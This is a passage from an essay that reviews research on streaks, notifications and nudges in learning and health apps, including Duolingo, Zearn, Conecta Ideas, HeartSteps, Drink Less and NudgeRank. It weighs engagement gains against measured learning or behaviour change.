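Another complaint about streaks is that people end up protecting the number instead of learning. UDaily's *Lerner research sheds light on the psychology behind streaks* recounts how the marketing researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch became interested in streaks during a trip to a brewery. Silverman's husband had been logging every craft beer he drank in an app, but he had forgotten to do so the week before and no longer saw the point.

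*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies of logged streaks, with more than 4,000 participants in total. It defines a streak as three or more consecutive repetitions. One study used data from a university fitness programme, and the others simulated apps for exercise, languages and games. The researchers describe several of the designs in *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, a summary published by INSEAD Knowledge.

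In one experiment, participants did three strength exercises, logged them in an app and then did a fourth. The researchers told some of them that the app had not logged the fourth. Participants then chose between another strength exercise and a different type of exercise. Among those with an intact logged streak, 66.23% chose another strength exercise, compared with 57.86% of those with a broken one. Both groups had done the same work and knew it, so the gap of about eight percentage points came from the log. The experiment measured switching rather than stopping, because those who turned down a strength exercise did another type instead.

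A second experiment tested whether displaying the streak makes a difference. Participants answered questions in Portuguese or Hawaiian. Those with an intact Portuguese streak were more likely to continue with Portuguese if the app highlighted the streak. Those with a broken streak were less likely to continue if the app highlighted the break than if it showed nothing.

Silverman's explanation is that keeping the streak becomes a goal in itself, so someone who misses a day fails at that goal as well as missing the activity. The effect was stronger when people blamed themselves for the break and weaker when they could repair it. Almost half of participants were willing to do something they disliked, such as watching an advertisement, to keep or repair a streak.

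This supports the complaint that people act to protect their streak count, because watching an advertisement doesn't teach them Portuguese. It doesn't show that they learn less as a result. The simulated streaks were also short and new, and people could easily be more motivated to protect a streak they have kept for three years.

Streaks can also lead people to accept worse terms. *The Motivating Power of Streaks* reports six experiments on paid work with 4,493 participants. People completed more tasks when their pay rose with each consecutive task than when they received a larger flat rate.

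Silverman and Barasch advise companies not to tell people they have broken a streak, to offer repairs, and to consider counting weeks instead of days. Duolingo's streak freezes and repairs fit this advice, but a widget that shows an unhappy owl after a skipped lesson does not, because it draws attention to the failure. However, in a 2023 interview with the University of Colorado Boulder, Barasch called streaks "a win-win" because people who track an activity are usually pushing themselves towards something they want.

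### Tests on real learners

Duolingo has reported that a new animation for extending a streak made new learners 1.7% more likely to be using the app a week later. *Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) cites two more of the company's results. Highlighting streaks raised daily active users by 1% and day-14 retention by 3%, and offering the wager at the end of a lesson raised day-7 retention by 14%. The wager had by far the largest effect, and it is also the feature that adds most directly to what a user can lose. None of these results includes a measure of learning.

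Aulagnon and colleagues ran a much more informative test in Peru. It covered 60,000 pupils in grades four to six who had used a maths app called Conecta Ideas during the school year. For six weeks of the summer break in 2022, the app offered 30 exercises a week, which no school required. The researchers randomly assigned 24,000 pupils to receive no messages and 12,000 to each of three kinds:

- a generic reminder every Monday
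- the Monday reminder plus a personalised one on Thursday, which urged pupils to do the exercises or congratulated them on having finished
- the Monday reminder plus a Thursday message about their streak of completed weeks

| Messages | Pupils who used the app at least once | Share of weeks in which those pupils used it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 31.7% |
| Generic | +1.4 points | +2.5 points |
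| Personalised | +3.8 points | +6.9 points |
| Streak | +2.8 points | +9.4 points |

The fairest comparison is between the personalised and streak messages, because both groups received messages twice a week. The personalised messages, which were friendly reminders without a streak, persuaded more pupils to start, while the streak messages were better at keeping them going. These differences roughly balanced out, and each kind of message about doubled total use.

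The researchers also checked whether broken streaks discouraged pupils. If they had, the streak group should have had longer runs of weeks away from the app than the personalised group, but it did not. This seems to conflict with Silverman and Barasch, but the Peruvian streaks were gentler than Duolingo's. They counted weeks, and the messages stressed the benefits of extending a streak or starting a new one. The study is good evidence that a streak can work without making people feel guilty, but little evidence of what happens when someone loses a 300-day streak.

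Pupils in the streak group also scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher on a final maths test than those who got no messages. If scores were normally distributed, that would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th to 57th. But only 1,503 of the 60,000 pupils took the test, and the streak group was more likely to take it, so the difference may partly reflect which pupils took it. Scores did not differ significantly among the three groups that received messages. The messages may have helped engaged pupils learn, but there is no good evidence that streaks helped them more than ordinary reminders would have.

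Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons, withdrew its original streak feature because a streak could end for reasons outside a learner's control and leave them discouraged. It later brought streaks back, and its *Keeping your streak alive* celebrates half a million students who maintained one in a single week.

### Duolingo's defence

In *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI, User Motivation*, a TIME interview by Javed (2026), von Ahn responded to a complaint from Javed's friends, who disliked the app's "guilt-tripping constant reminders". He said that staying motivated is the hardest part of learning alone, and that reaching a good level in a language takes hundreds or thousands of hours. He argued that most people say they want to learn and then open Instagram or TikTok, and that what people say, do and think are "completely different things".

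Much of this is true. Many people wish they had practised more, and a prompt that gets them past a lazy evening serves a goal they chose. But if someone can open Instagram and still want to learn Swedish, they can also open Duolingo at 11:55 p.m. without wanting the lesson. By Von Ahn's reasoning, then, daily activity is not a reliable sign that users are getting what they want. Duolingo would have to ask them or test what they have learned.

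Mazal's team modelled the rates at which Duolingo users move between active and inactive groups, and simulated improving each rate by 2% every quarter for three years. The rate at which current users, meaning those active that day and at least once in the previous six, came back the next day had five times the effect on daily active users of the next best rate, because people who return stay in the group and can return again. If 80% of users come back each day, a run of daily use lasts five days on average, and at 90% it lasts ten. Streaks suited the aim of raising this rate because, according to Mazal, people care a bit more about returning with each day they add.

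The team had also noticed that people with a ten-day streak were much less likely to leave. Mazal admits that much of this was correlation and selection bias, since keen learners keep streaks and would have stayed anyway. Duolingo is less careful on its blog, where it tells users that learners who reach seven days are 3.6 times more likely to finish their course.

An invented example shows how such a figure could arise even if streaks had no effect. Of 10,000 learners, 2,000 are determined and 8,000 are casual. Among the determined learners, 80% reach a seven-day streak and 20% finish the course. Among the casual learners, 10% reach the streak and 3% finish. Within each group, learners with and without a streak are equally likely to finish. The 2,400 learners with a streak then include 344 finishers, or 14.3%, compared with 3.9% of everyone else. Streak holders are about 3.7 times as likely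 to finish, but only because more of them were determined to begin with.

Mazal's team did accept one firm limit. The head of Groupon, a discount-voucher company, had told von Ahn how its staff kept testing more emails, from one a day to as many as five, until people stopped responding. Duolingo adopted the rule "protect the channel". Its staff could freely change the timing, text and images of notifications, but they needed a strong justification and the chief executive's approval to send more. The rule limits how many messages users receive, but it doesn't restrain guilt-inducing wording unless that wording makes people switch notifications off.

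### A staff bonus for daily users

Duolingo's employees now have a financial stake in the growth of daily active users. In the third quarter of 2026, the company set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus tied to a fourth-quarter growth goal, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), which cites the company's SEC filing. The sum equals nearly half of the quarter's operating income of $24.2 million. Daily active users had by then reached 64.9 million.

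Sriram reports that Duolingo has put user growth ahead of near-term revenue this year. Von Ahn attributes the growth to that strategy and to better teaching. But a person who repeats an easy lesson just before midnight to save a streak counts towards the bonus goal as much as one who masters a new unit. Duolingo already checks mastery at the end of each unit, so it could make part of the bonus depend on how many people pass those checks.

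## Whether nudges improve learning: Zearn Math and online courses

Duolingo's published experiments measure lessons and returning users, so they don't show whether a prompt helps anyone learn. Large trials on school and university platforms come closer to answering that question. The biggest was on Zearn Math, a non-profit platform that about a quarter of American elementary-school pupils use for maths.

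### The Zearn megastudy

A megastudy tests many interventions at once on the same population, with the same measure of success, so the results are comparable. In *A national megastudy shows that email nudges to elementary school teachers boost…* (2025), Duckworth, Ko and colleagues randomly assigned 140,461 teachers, who taught 2,992,027 pupils, to 16 groups. Fifteen groups each received a different set of weekly emails for four weeks in autumn 2021. One set asked teachers to log in and check their pupils' progress. Others offered teaching tips, a printable lesson planner, or classroom posters with celebrities' selfies. The control group also got a weekly email, which told teachers to "keep Zearning" and reminded them that opening Zearn's emails earned raffle tickets.

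Over the four weeks, pupils in the control group completed an average of 1.78 lessons, and those whose teachers received any of the 15 sets completed 1.81. This 1.89% gain amounts to one extra lesson for every 29 pupils. The average teacher in the study had 21 pupils, so a typical teacher's pupils together completed less than one extra lesson.

| Comparison | Gain | Extra lessons per pupil in four weeks | Pupils per extra lesson |
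|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 sets, against the plain reminder | 1.89% | 0.034 | 29 |
| Best set, as measured | 5.06% | 0.09 | 11 |
| Best set, corrected for luck | 3.30% | 0.06 | 17 |
| Emails with data on the teacher's own pupils, against those without | 2.26% | 0.04 | 25 |

The correction in the third row is for the "winner's curse". When 15 sets compete, the top one has probably had some luck, so its measured effect is too high. Duckworth and colleagues shrank it much as Duolingo shrinks the scores of new reminder templates. The winning set, which asked teachers to log in each week, was the only one whose effect stayed statistically significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons. But they could not rule out that one of eleven other sets was really the best.

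Oddly, the winning emails did not measurably increase teacher logins, even though logging in was the one thing they asked teachers to do. Duckworth and colleagues point out that pupils can use Zearn without their teacher logging in. Perhaps the emails reminded some teachers to set aside more class time for Zearn, but the trial did not measure that.

The finding that emails about a teacher's own pupils did better than other emails is more useful to anyone writing such messages. Some of these emails quoted the pupils' figures, such as "Last week, your students completed 2.1 lessons", and others linked to them. The finding needs a separate test, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and the emails also differed in other ways.

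The gains also lasted, with pupils still completing about 0.03 extra lessons every four weeks during the eight weeks after the last email. Over all twelve weeks, the emails produced some 237,000 extra lessons among about 2.4 million pupils, or about one for every ten. Teachers opened only a quarter of the emails, and because of an error Zearn sent none to almost a tenth of teachers, so the effect on a teacher who read every message was probably larger. Emails cost so little that even the average effect might justify sending them, though they take up teachers' attention. Robin Lake, who directs a research centre on public education and was not involved in the study, told Education Week (2025) that teachers are typically "overwhelmed" by new technology and have little time to explore data tools.

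The study measured progress on the platform, although the paper's full title refers to boosting "math achievement". Progress is a better measure than minutes or visits, because a pupil has to score 100% on a closing quiz to finish a Zearn lesson. Earlier research without random assignment had also linked regular use of Zearn to higher state test scores. But if teachers dropped other maths work to fit in the extra lessons, their pupils may have learned no more maths overall.

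The emails went to teachers, who decide how a class spends its time. Teachers lose nothing by ignoring them, and pupils never see them. The trial is therefore weak evidence about notifications meant to get a child, or an adult learning alone, to open an app.

Before the results were known, Duckworth and colleagues asked three groups to forecast the emails' effect. The scientists who helped design the emails expected an average of 1.07 extra lessons per pupil, a sample of teachers expected 2.90 and Zearn's staff expected 3.87. All three forecasts were at least 30 times too high. The groups largely agreed on which sets of emails would do best, but their rankings did not reliably match the results.

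### Plans, limits and reminders in online courses

Two of the Zearn sets asked teachers to plan the week's lessons in advance, and neither had a detectable effect. Planning had looked more promising in massive open online courses, which are free university courses that anyone can join and most people abandon. In *Planning Prompts Increase and Forecast Course Completion in Massive Open Online Courses*, Yeomans and Reich (2017) tested a pre-course survey question that asked students when and how they would fit in the work. Young (2020) reports in *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and 'Deflating' — Result* that this raised completion by as much as 29% in the team's early research.

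Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues then tested planning and other short exercises on a quarter of a million students in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford, and reported the results in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education* (2020). Students who made plans were more active for the first week or two, so a company that judged the exercise by day-7 retention might well have called it a success. But the difference faded, and those students were no more likely to finish. Reich told Young that the experience was "depressing, frustrating and deflating".

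Another exercise asked students to connect the course with their own values. It raised completion rates among students in developing countries, but only in courses where those students had been finishing less often than others. The researchers found little evidence that machine learning could predict which courses those would be, or learn which exercise to give each student. Learning which reminders work is easier for Duolingo's algorithm because it gets a result within two hours and can send another reminder the next day, while a course provider waits months for a single result per student.

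Patterson (2015), in *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, compared reminders with a commitment device, a tool that lets people restrict their own later choices. The 657 participants were taking a nine-week statistics course from Stanford, and all of them installed software that tracked their computer use. Patterson randomly assigned them to four groups:

- The control group got the tracking software and nothing else.
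- The commitment group had a daily time limit on distracting websites, which started at the goal each student had given in a survey. Past the limit, the software blocked those sites, and students had to give a reason for unblocking each one.
- The reminder group saw an on-screen message, with a link to the course, after every half-hour on distracting sites.
- The focus group could choose to block distracting sites for up to an hour when they opened the course.

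Students with the daily limit spent 5.5 more hours (24%) on the course than the control group, and their completion rate was 11 percentage points higher, at roughly 38% compared with 27%. The focus tool had no statistically significant effect. Students in the reminder group saw an average of 48 reminders, and their completion rate was only one percentage point above the control group's.

That last estimate is very imprecise. Patterson's figures are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 11, so reminders could still have a useful effect. There is stronger evidence that the limit worked better than the reminders, as the two groups differed by 8.8 hours of course time. But students with a limit also got an email every morning telling them what it was, which may explain some of the benefit. The students were also volunteers who, on average, wanted to spend an hour a day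 less on distracting sites. A limit forced on people who didn't want this could work quite differently.

### Prompts sent to the learner

Some newer trials test messages that reach learners while they are working. *Will They Try Again?* describes one on Siyavula, an online tutoring system for maths and science, in which 164,532 pupils in grades 8 to 12 completed 17 million practice problems. Pupils who get a problem wrong often choose not to try again. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to get a written message at that point, a different default option, both or neither. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the message raised the rate of trying again by 2%, and the different default raised it by 9%. Trying again is closer to learning than opening an app is, but pupils can do it by guessing.

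An AI tutor can also comment on a learner's work. In *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026), one group had a tutor that could send messages without being asked, while two other groups had tutors that only replied. The proactive tutor sent each learner an average of 4.2 unprompted messages and 16.2 replies. All three groups improved between the first test and the last, with no significant difference among them.

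Learners who knew little at the start may have gained more from the proactive tutor. Among those who scored 1 on the first test, its estimated advantage over a similar tutor that waited for questions was 1.08 points, but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 2.35. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis for a larger study. The hypothesis makes sense because beginners often don't know what to ask.

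There is less evidence on AI-written reminders sent outside lessons. *Generative AI-Driven Personalized Nudges* describes a 14-day diary study with 32 university students, far too few to detect effects as small as Zearn's. The Fordham Institute describes "mostly encouraging" results from a randomised trial of chatbot text messages among more than 500 students in an online politics course at Georgia State University.

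More messages may not help. In the University of Michigan's *New Study Shows Custom Email Nudges Boost STEM Assignment Grades*, a second reminder seemed redundant once a student had viewed the first. But the study compared students who viewed the emails with students who did not, and those who read course emails are probably more diligent anyway.

Prompts may work better for a single decision than for months of study. Austin, Farmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of An Automatic Notification Tool to Increase Participation*, tested a tool meant to bring more high-school students into advanced courses. Students in the groups that used it were 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to plan an advanced course for Grade 11, a very large effect for this kind of research. The tool did not significantly improve their Grade 10 course outcomes.

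### What research on nudges in general has found

Zearn's 1.89% looks tiny beside the published research on nudges. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 450 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. These figures are in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. An effect of 0.43 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 67th. The average effect in the Zearn trial was 0.01, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile by less than half a percentile point.

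Publication bias could explain much of the difference. Suppose 100 teams test a reminder that does nothing. By chance, about half will see some improvement and a few will see a large one. If only the teams that saw an improvement publish, anyone who averages the published studies will conclude that the reminder works.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for publication bias, and the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. The estimate was 0.00 for nudges that give people information and 0.01 for those that help people act on their intentions, including reminders. For nudges that change how options are arranged, such as defaults, it was 0.12, and the evidence was inconclusive. The Siyavula trial fits this pattern, since the default had a much larger effect than the message.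 *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), another reply to Mertens, also put the average at about zero.

Some nudges can work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that both replies assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centred near zero implies that about half of all nudges backfire and that researchers hid most of those failures. But the same data would also fit if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired. Among the nudges that work in the intended direction, Replication Index calculates an average effect of 0.26 from one model and 0.44 from the other.

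The point about variation is right, but those two averages are less encouraging than they look. Averaging only the positive half of a set of results centred on zero will always give a positive number. To benefit from the variation, a designer would have to know in advance which nudges would have positive results, and the scientists, staff and teachers who made forecasts for Zearn could not reliably predict this.

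The studies are also very different. In one study in the Mertens data, cafeteria customers ate more when they were served bigger portions, which is weak evidence about the effect of emails from a maths platform. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that such differences make the overall average meaningless.

Trials that nobody selected for publication avoid much of this dispute. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every trial run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for government. The average nudge in these trials raised take-up of the desired option by 1.4 percentage points, or 8.0%, compared with 8.7 points, or 33.4%, in academic journals. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

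Their figure, which is small but well above zero, is probably the best guide to what a new nudge will do. It is also a reason to be cautious about results companies publish. Duolingo, for example, has described only a few of its A/B tests, mostly ones that worked. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) is more recent and covers incentives and training as well as nudges, in health, finance and sustainability. It pools 269 earlier meta-analyses, and the average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction for publication bias.

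*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that the effect of a nudge depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours. Telling people about the nudge does not seem to change how well it works. If that holds for notifications, a learning app could explain why it sent a reminder when it did without making the reminder much less effective. Doing so would answer Susser and colleagues' objection to hidden influence.

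### Whether extra use becomes learning

Heavier users of a learning app usually score higher. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Among pupils who had the tutor, each additional question answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test, after adjusting for earlier attainment. The researchers warn that answering more questions may not have caused the higher marks, since motivated pupils both answer more and learn more.

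Duolingo researchers have tried to separate learning from engagement. In *Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale*, Portnoff, Gustafson and colleagues describe a quiz at the end of each unit, with items that never appear in lessons. At the time, each Duolingo topic had a compulsory basic level and four harder, optional ones. Learners who completed more of the optional levels improved more on the quiz. Portnoff and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of people who choose extra work might have improved more anyway.

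Portnoff and colleagues therefore ran another analysis using review questions, which Duolingo includes in later lessons. Among learners who had started the same optional level, they compared those who had just completed the lesson a question came from with those who had stopped one lesson earlier. The two groups should be similar in motivation, so a difference in accuracy is better evidence that the lesson itself helped. From this comparison, they report a causal link between practice at the harder levels and accuracy. However, the review questions use sentences from the lessons, so the link may partly reflect people remembering sentences they have practised.

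This is reasonable evidence that Duolingo lessons can teach, but it doesn't show that a lesson someone does because of a reminder or a streak teaches as much. In the quiz analysis, completing one more level raised a learner's score more than one more session of general practice, yet either is enough to keep a streak. The quiz model also doesn't include streak length, so it can't show whether someone with a 300-day streak knows more than someone who did the same lessons with gaps.

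An experiment in Ecuador tested more directly what happens when pupils spend extra time on a platform. Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023), in *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning*, studied over 45,000 high-school students whose online courses were part of their schooling. Students who received a lottery ticket for each lesson they finished spent about 76 more minutes on the platform than the control group, but their knowledge scores were practically the same (a difference of 0.007 standard deviations). In another region, students who also needed good scores on the platform's tasks to earn tickets spent about 91 extra minutes and did slightly worse on the knowledge test, though that could have been chance.

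The average student in the control group spent 29 hours on the platform, so the first lottery added only about 4% to that time. If learning rose in proportion, the gain could have been too small to detect. The result still shows that engagement can clearly rise without a detectable rise in knowledge. On-screen messages of encouragement had no significant effect on engagement or knowledge.

Supervision did help. Ministry of Education staff received weekly progress reports on some schools, while in the others only the teachers saw the data. After eight weeks, students in the centrally monitored schools were about two lessons ahead. The ministry then sent every school a stern letter, and the other schools caught up in a rush. By week 11 the two groups had done similar amounts of study, but students in the monitored schools scored 0.126 standard deviations higher on the knowledge test, perhaps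 because they had worked more evenly through the term. Duolingo could make a similar argument for daily reminders, since they also spread practice out, but Asanov and colleagues tested management by a ministry with authority over the schools.

The students with a time limit in Patterson's trial got better grades, but not necessarily because they learned more. Homework made up 45% of the grade, so students who handed in more of it would have scored higher even if they understood no more.

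### Notifications that interrupt study

A reminder can also interrupt someone who is already studying something else. Eddington, Poulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Student programming behavior with and without phone notification suppression*, followed 22 students on an introductory programming course through eight assignments. For about half the assignments, the researchers asked the students to run a phone app that blocked notifications. Software on the students' laptops recorded every keystroke, and the researchers counted a pause of five minutes or more as a break.

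With notifications blocked, students took about 19% fewer breaks for the same amount of typing, but their breaks were as long as before. Fourteen students took fewer breaks, and the other eight took as many or more. The researchers suggest that anxiety or fear of missing out may explain the increases.

The 19% may overstate the effect of blocking notifications alone. The app blocked them only while it was open on the screen, and the researchers also counted a locked phone as blocked. A student who picked up the phone to browse no longer counted as blocked, so part of the difference may come from not using the phone at all. Students could also turn the app off at any time, and they may have kept it on when they already meant to concentrate.

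Other research that Eddington and colleagues review supports the same conclusion. In one experiment, students learned less from a short lecture when they received notifications from smartphone games, and a meta-analysis found that phone distraction harms immediate recall. But muting a phone does not always reduce its use, because some people check it more often when they worry about missing something. In two classroom trials, students did worse with unrestricted phones than with a ban, but their results improved when a teacher guided their phone use.

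Learning apps send some of these notifications themselves. Duolingo times its main reminder by when the user last practised, so it can interrupt a student's chemistry homework. Patterson's reminders avoided this problem by appearing only after a student had spent half an hour on distracting websites. A phone app usually cannot detect what its user is doing elsewhere, but it could let students choose hours when it sends no reminders.

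## Health apps that test prompts against the user's goal

HeartSteps, a walking app built by university researchers, lets people choose five times of day when it may prompt them. Its prompts suggest a walk or a break from sitting, and are tailored to the person's situation, such as the weather or where they are. The researchers judge a prompt by how many steps the person takes in the next 30 minutes, so a prompt can succeed if someone reads it on the phone's screen and goes for a walk without opening the app.

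### How a micro-randomised trial works

In an A/B test, chance decides once which version of a product a person gets. Klasnja and colleagues (2015) proposed the micro-randomised trial, in which chance decides again at every decision point, meaning every moment at which the app could send a prompt. HeartSteps works like this:

1. One of the person's chosen times arrives, and the app checks whether a prompt would be appropriate. Someone who seems to be driving gets nothing.
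2. The app makes a random choice. In the first trial, it sent a prompt with a probability of 60%.
3. A wearable tracker counts the person's steps over the next 30 minutes, with or without a prompt.
4. At the end of the trial, the researchers compare the half-hours that followed a prompt with those that did not.

People walk more on some days than others, but these differences should even out because the half-hours with a prompt were chosen at random. Even a small trial produces a lot of data: 44 people with five decision points a day for six weeks provide up to 9,240 random choices. Researchers can also compare early days with late ones to see whether the effect fades.

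The result measures the effect of one prompt on someone who already gets others. It doesn't show whether people with the app walk more over a year than people without it.

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports the first HeartSteps trial, which had 44 participants and lasted six weeks. On average, a prompt added 35 steps (14%) to the 253 that people otherwise took in a half-hour, but this gain narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). At the start of the trial, a prompt added 167 steps (66%), but the effect then shrank. If it fell in a straight line, it would have had to reach zero in the fourth week to average 35 steps.

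Suggestions to walk did better than the average, adding 59 steps overall and 271 at the start. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

A company that tested these prompts for only a few days would have greatly overestimated their effect, as with the planning exercises in online courses. A half-hour count also can't distinguish an extra walk from one the person would have taken an hour later without the prompt. Duolingo's two-hour window for lessons has the same weakness.

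### A cost for every prompt

If prompts lose their effect with repetition, software that accounts only for the next half-hour will send too many. In *Personalized HeartSteps*, Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) describe a later version that tries to prevent this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. They built it for a 90-day trial with people who had mildly raised blood pressure.

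The software keeps a running measure of recent prompts, called the dosage, and updates it at each decision point:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if a prompt has gone out since the last decision point

A single prompt after a long silence gives a dosage of 1, which halves in just under three days if no more prompts follow. The dosage climbs towards 20 for someone who gets a prompt at all five times every day. In the first trial's data, people with a higher dosage seemed to respond less to the next prompt and to walk less later on.

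From such data, the software estimates the cost of sending a prompt at the current dosage:

η = γ × (expected future reward without a prompt now − expected future reward with one)

The reward is the logarithm of the step count in the half-hour after each decision point, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The software estimates the probability that the immediate gain exceeds η, and sends the prompt with that probability. Liao and colleagues keep the probability of sending between 10% and 80%, so that there is enough randomness to keep measuring the effect of prompts.

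Suppose the software estimates that a prompt will raise the logarithm of the step count by 0.10, which is about 10% more steps, with a standard error of 0.10. If any increase makes the prompt worth sending, the probability that it is worth sending is 84%, which the upper limit reduces to 80%. If the increase must exceed 0.10, the probability is 50%, and if it must exceed 0.20, the probability is 16%.

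ByteDance's penalty at Douyin applies only when a person disables notifications, whereas the penalty in HeartSteps can also reflect prompts that people put up with. But HeartSteps measures its penalty in lost steps, so it doesn't include the harm from a prompt that annoys someone who walks just as much afterwards.

Liao and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation based on 37 participants from the first trial. For 29 of them, it earned more reward than a standard bandit algorithm that did not account for later effects. The bandit algorithm also lacked another of the method's corrections, so accounting for later effects may explain only part of the advantage.

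Seven of the first eight people to use the new version walked more once the prompts began than in their first week, when they had only worn a tracker. The average increase across all eight was 125 steps per half-hour. The comparison had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from the prompts.

The software was also slow to reduce its prompts for two of the eight people. One did not respond to the prompts, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 20% and 40%, or about one to two prompts a day. The other responded strongly at first but less from about 10 July, and the software did not start sending fewer prompts until 16 July. Liao and colleagues judged both cases to be faults and began revising the algorithm.

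*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports four HeartSteps deployments so far and a fifth in preparation. Since the first deployment, the team has dropped options that didn't work and changed the reward. The paper lists step counts, people's feelings about physical activity and engagement with the app as possible rewards. Rewarding engagement would bring back the problem that counting steps avoids, but the team has a reason to care about engagement, because people who abandon the app get no more help from it.

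### Opening Drink Less and drinking less

Drink Less is a free British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. It sends its daily notification by a fixed rule, without machine learning, but trials of the app have measured both engagement and drinking.

*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a micro-randomised trial with 349 new users whose answers to a questionnaire suggested they drank too much. At 8 p.m. each day for 30 days, the app sent either its standard message, "Please complete your drinks and mood diary" (30% probability), one of 30 new messages (30%), or nothing (40%).

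| Message at 8 p.m. | Opened the app within an hour | Opened the app within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 28.0% |
| Standard | 13.1% | 34.2% |
| New | 12.2% | 35.1% |

After adjusting for differences between users, Bell and colleagues found that a notification made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app within the hour, but only about 1.3 times as likely to open it within 24 hours. Per 100 evenings, notifications added about nine openings in the first hour and fewer than seven over the full 24 hours. So roughly a quarter of the early gain probably came from people who would have opened the app later anyway.

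The new messages gave people a reason to use a feature, such as "Setting a doable goal can help you drink less". At least in this app, they worked about as well as the standard message.

Bell and colleagues also followed 120 users who got the standard message every morning and 97 who got no notifications. The group without notifications stopped using the app after a median of 7 days, compared with 11 days for the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to establish whether notifications prolong use. It recruited 598 people instead of the planned 2,000, partly because 40% of users refused consent. It also could not establish whether the effect of a notification fades, since the estimates are compatible with the effect halving over the month or growing by about 40%.

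The trial provides no evidence on drinking. People left gaps in their diaries or filled in several days at once, so Bell and colleagues considered the entries too unreliable to analyse.

A larger trial did measure drinking, though it tested the whole app rather than its notifications. In *Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care*, Oldham, Beard and colleagues (2024) randomly directed 5,602 people who wanted to drink less either to the app or to a National Health Service webpage with advice. After six months, the app group reported cutting their weekly drinking by 0.98 UK units (about 8 grams of alcohol) more than the webpage group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

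About a fifth of participants did not answer the final survey, and the main analysis assumed that they were still drinking as much as at the start. When the researchers instead estimated the missing answers statistically, the difference rose to 2.00 units and became significant. The app probably helps a little, but the result depends on assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

Garnett, Dinu and colleagues (2024), in *Do engagement and behavioural mechanisms underpin the effectiveness of the Drink Less app?*, looked for what explained the reduction. Among people directed to the app, they found no sign that it depended on the number of sessions, minutes or days of use, or the number of screens viewed. The median person spent ten minutes on the app in six months. Tracking their drinks did seem to matter, and accounted for about a tenth of the app's estimated effect.

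This analysis is weaker evidence than the trial, because nobody randomly assigned people to use the app more or to track their drinks. People who are managing to cut down may find it easier to record what they drink. Even so, the results give little support for rewarding a prompting system for visits. It would be better to reward it for completed diary entries, since tracking is at least a plausible way to drink less and the standard notification is already a reminder to do it.

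### NudgeRank's million users

NudgeRank is a commercial system that chooses health notifications for more than 1.1 million people in Singapore. In *NudgeRank*, Chiam, Lim and Teredesai (2024) describe how the system works and what it achieved. All three work for CueZen, which makes the system.

Health-programme staff write the messages and specify who may receive each one. A model then ranks the messages each person may receive, using factors such as their age, recent activity and responses to earlier messages. It sends at most one message a day, and if the person rates a message "not useful", it doesn't send that message again for a week.

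CueZen tuned the model to predict which messages people would open or rate, on the theory that engaging with a message is the first step towards changing behaviour. The system therefore still chooses messages by predicted engagement, and the company measured physical activity separately.

In that test, 84,764 people received nudges for 12 weeks and a matched group of 84,903 did not. Among people enrolled only in a physical activity programme, nudged users took 6.17% more steps a day and did 7.61% more minutes of moderate or vigorous exercise a week. These are the headline figures, but the appendix shows that they come from the smaller of two groups. Most participants were also in a nutrition programme, and their increases were only 1.89% in steps and 2.46% in exercise.

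| Group | People | Daily steps before | Daily steps during the test | Weekly exercise minutes before | Weekly exercise minutes during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity programme only, nudged | 7,436 | 3,153 | 3,088 | 40.0 | 50.6 |
| Activity programme only, not nudged | 7,465 | 3,138 | 2,909 | 39.5 | 47.0 |
| Both programmes, nudged | 77,328 | 4,159 | 3,900 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Both programmes, not nudged | 77,438 | 4,154 | 3,827 | 85.8 | 86.2 |

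Across all participants, the gain was about 82 steps a day (2.2%), or roughly a minute's walk. Steps fell in all four groups, so the nudges slowed a decline. Among people in both programmes, nudged users did 2.2 minutes more exercise a week than the others, but they were already a minute ahead before the test. These benefits are small for any one person, but the low cost may justify the nudges, as with Zearn's emails.

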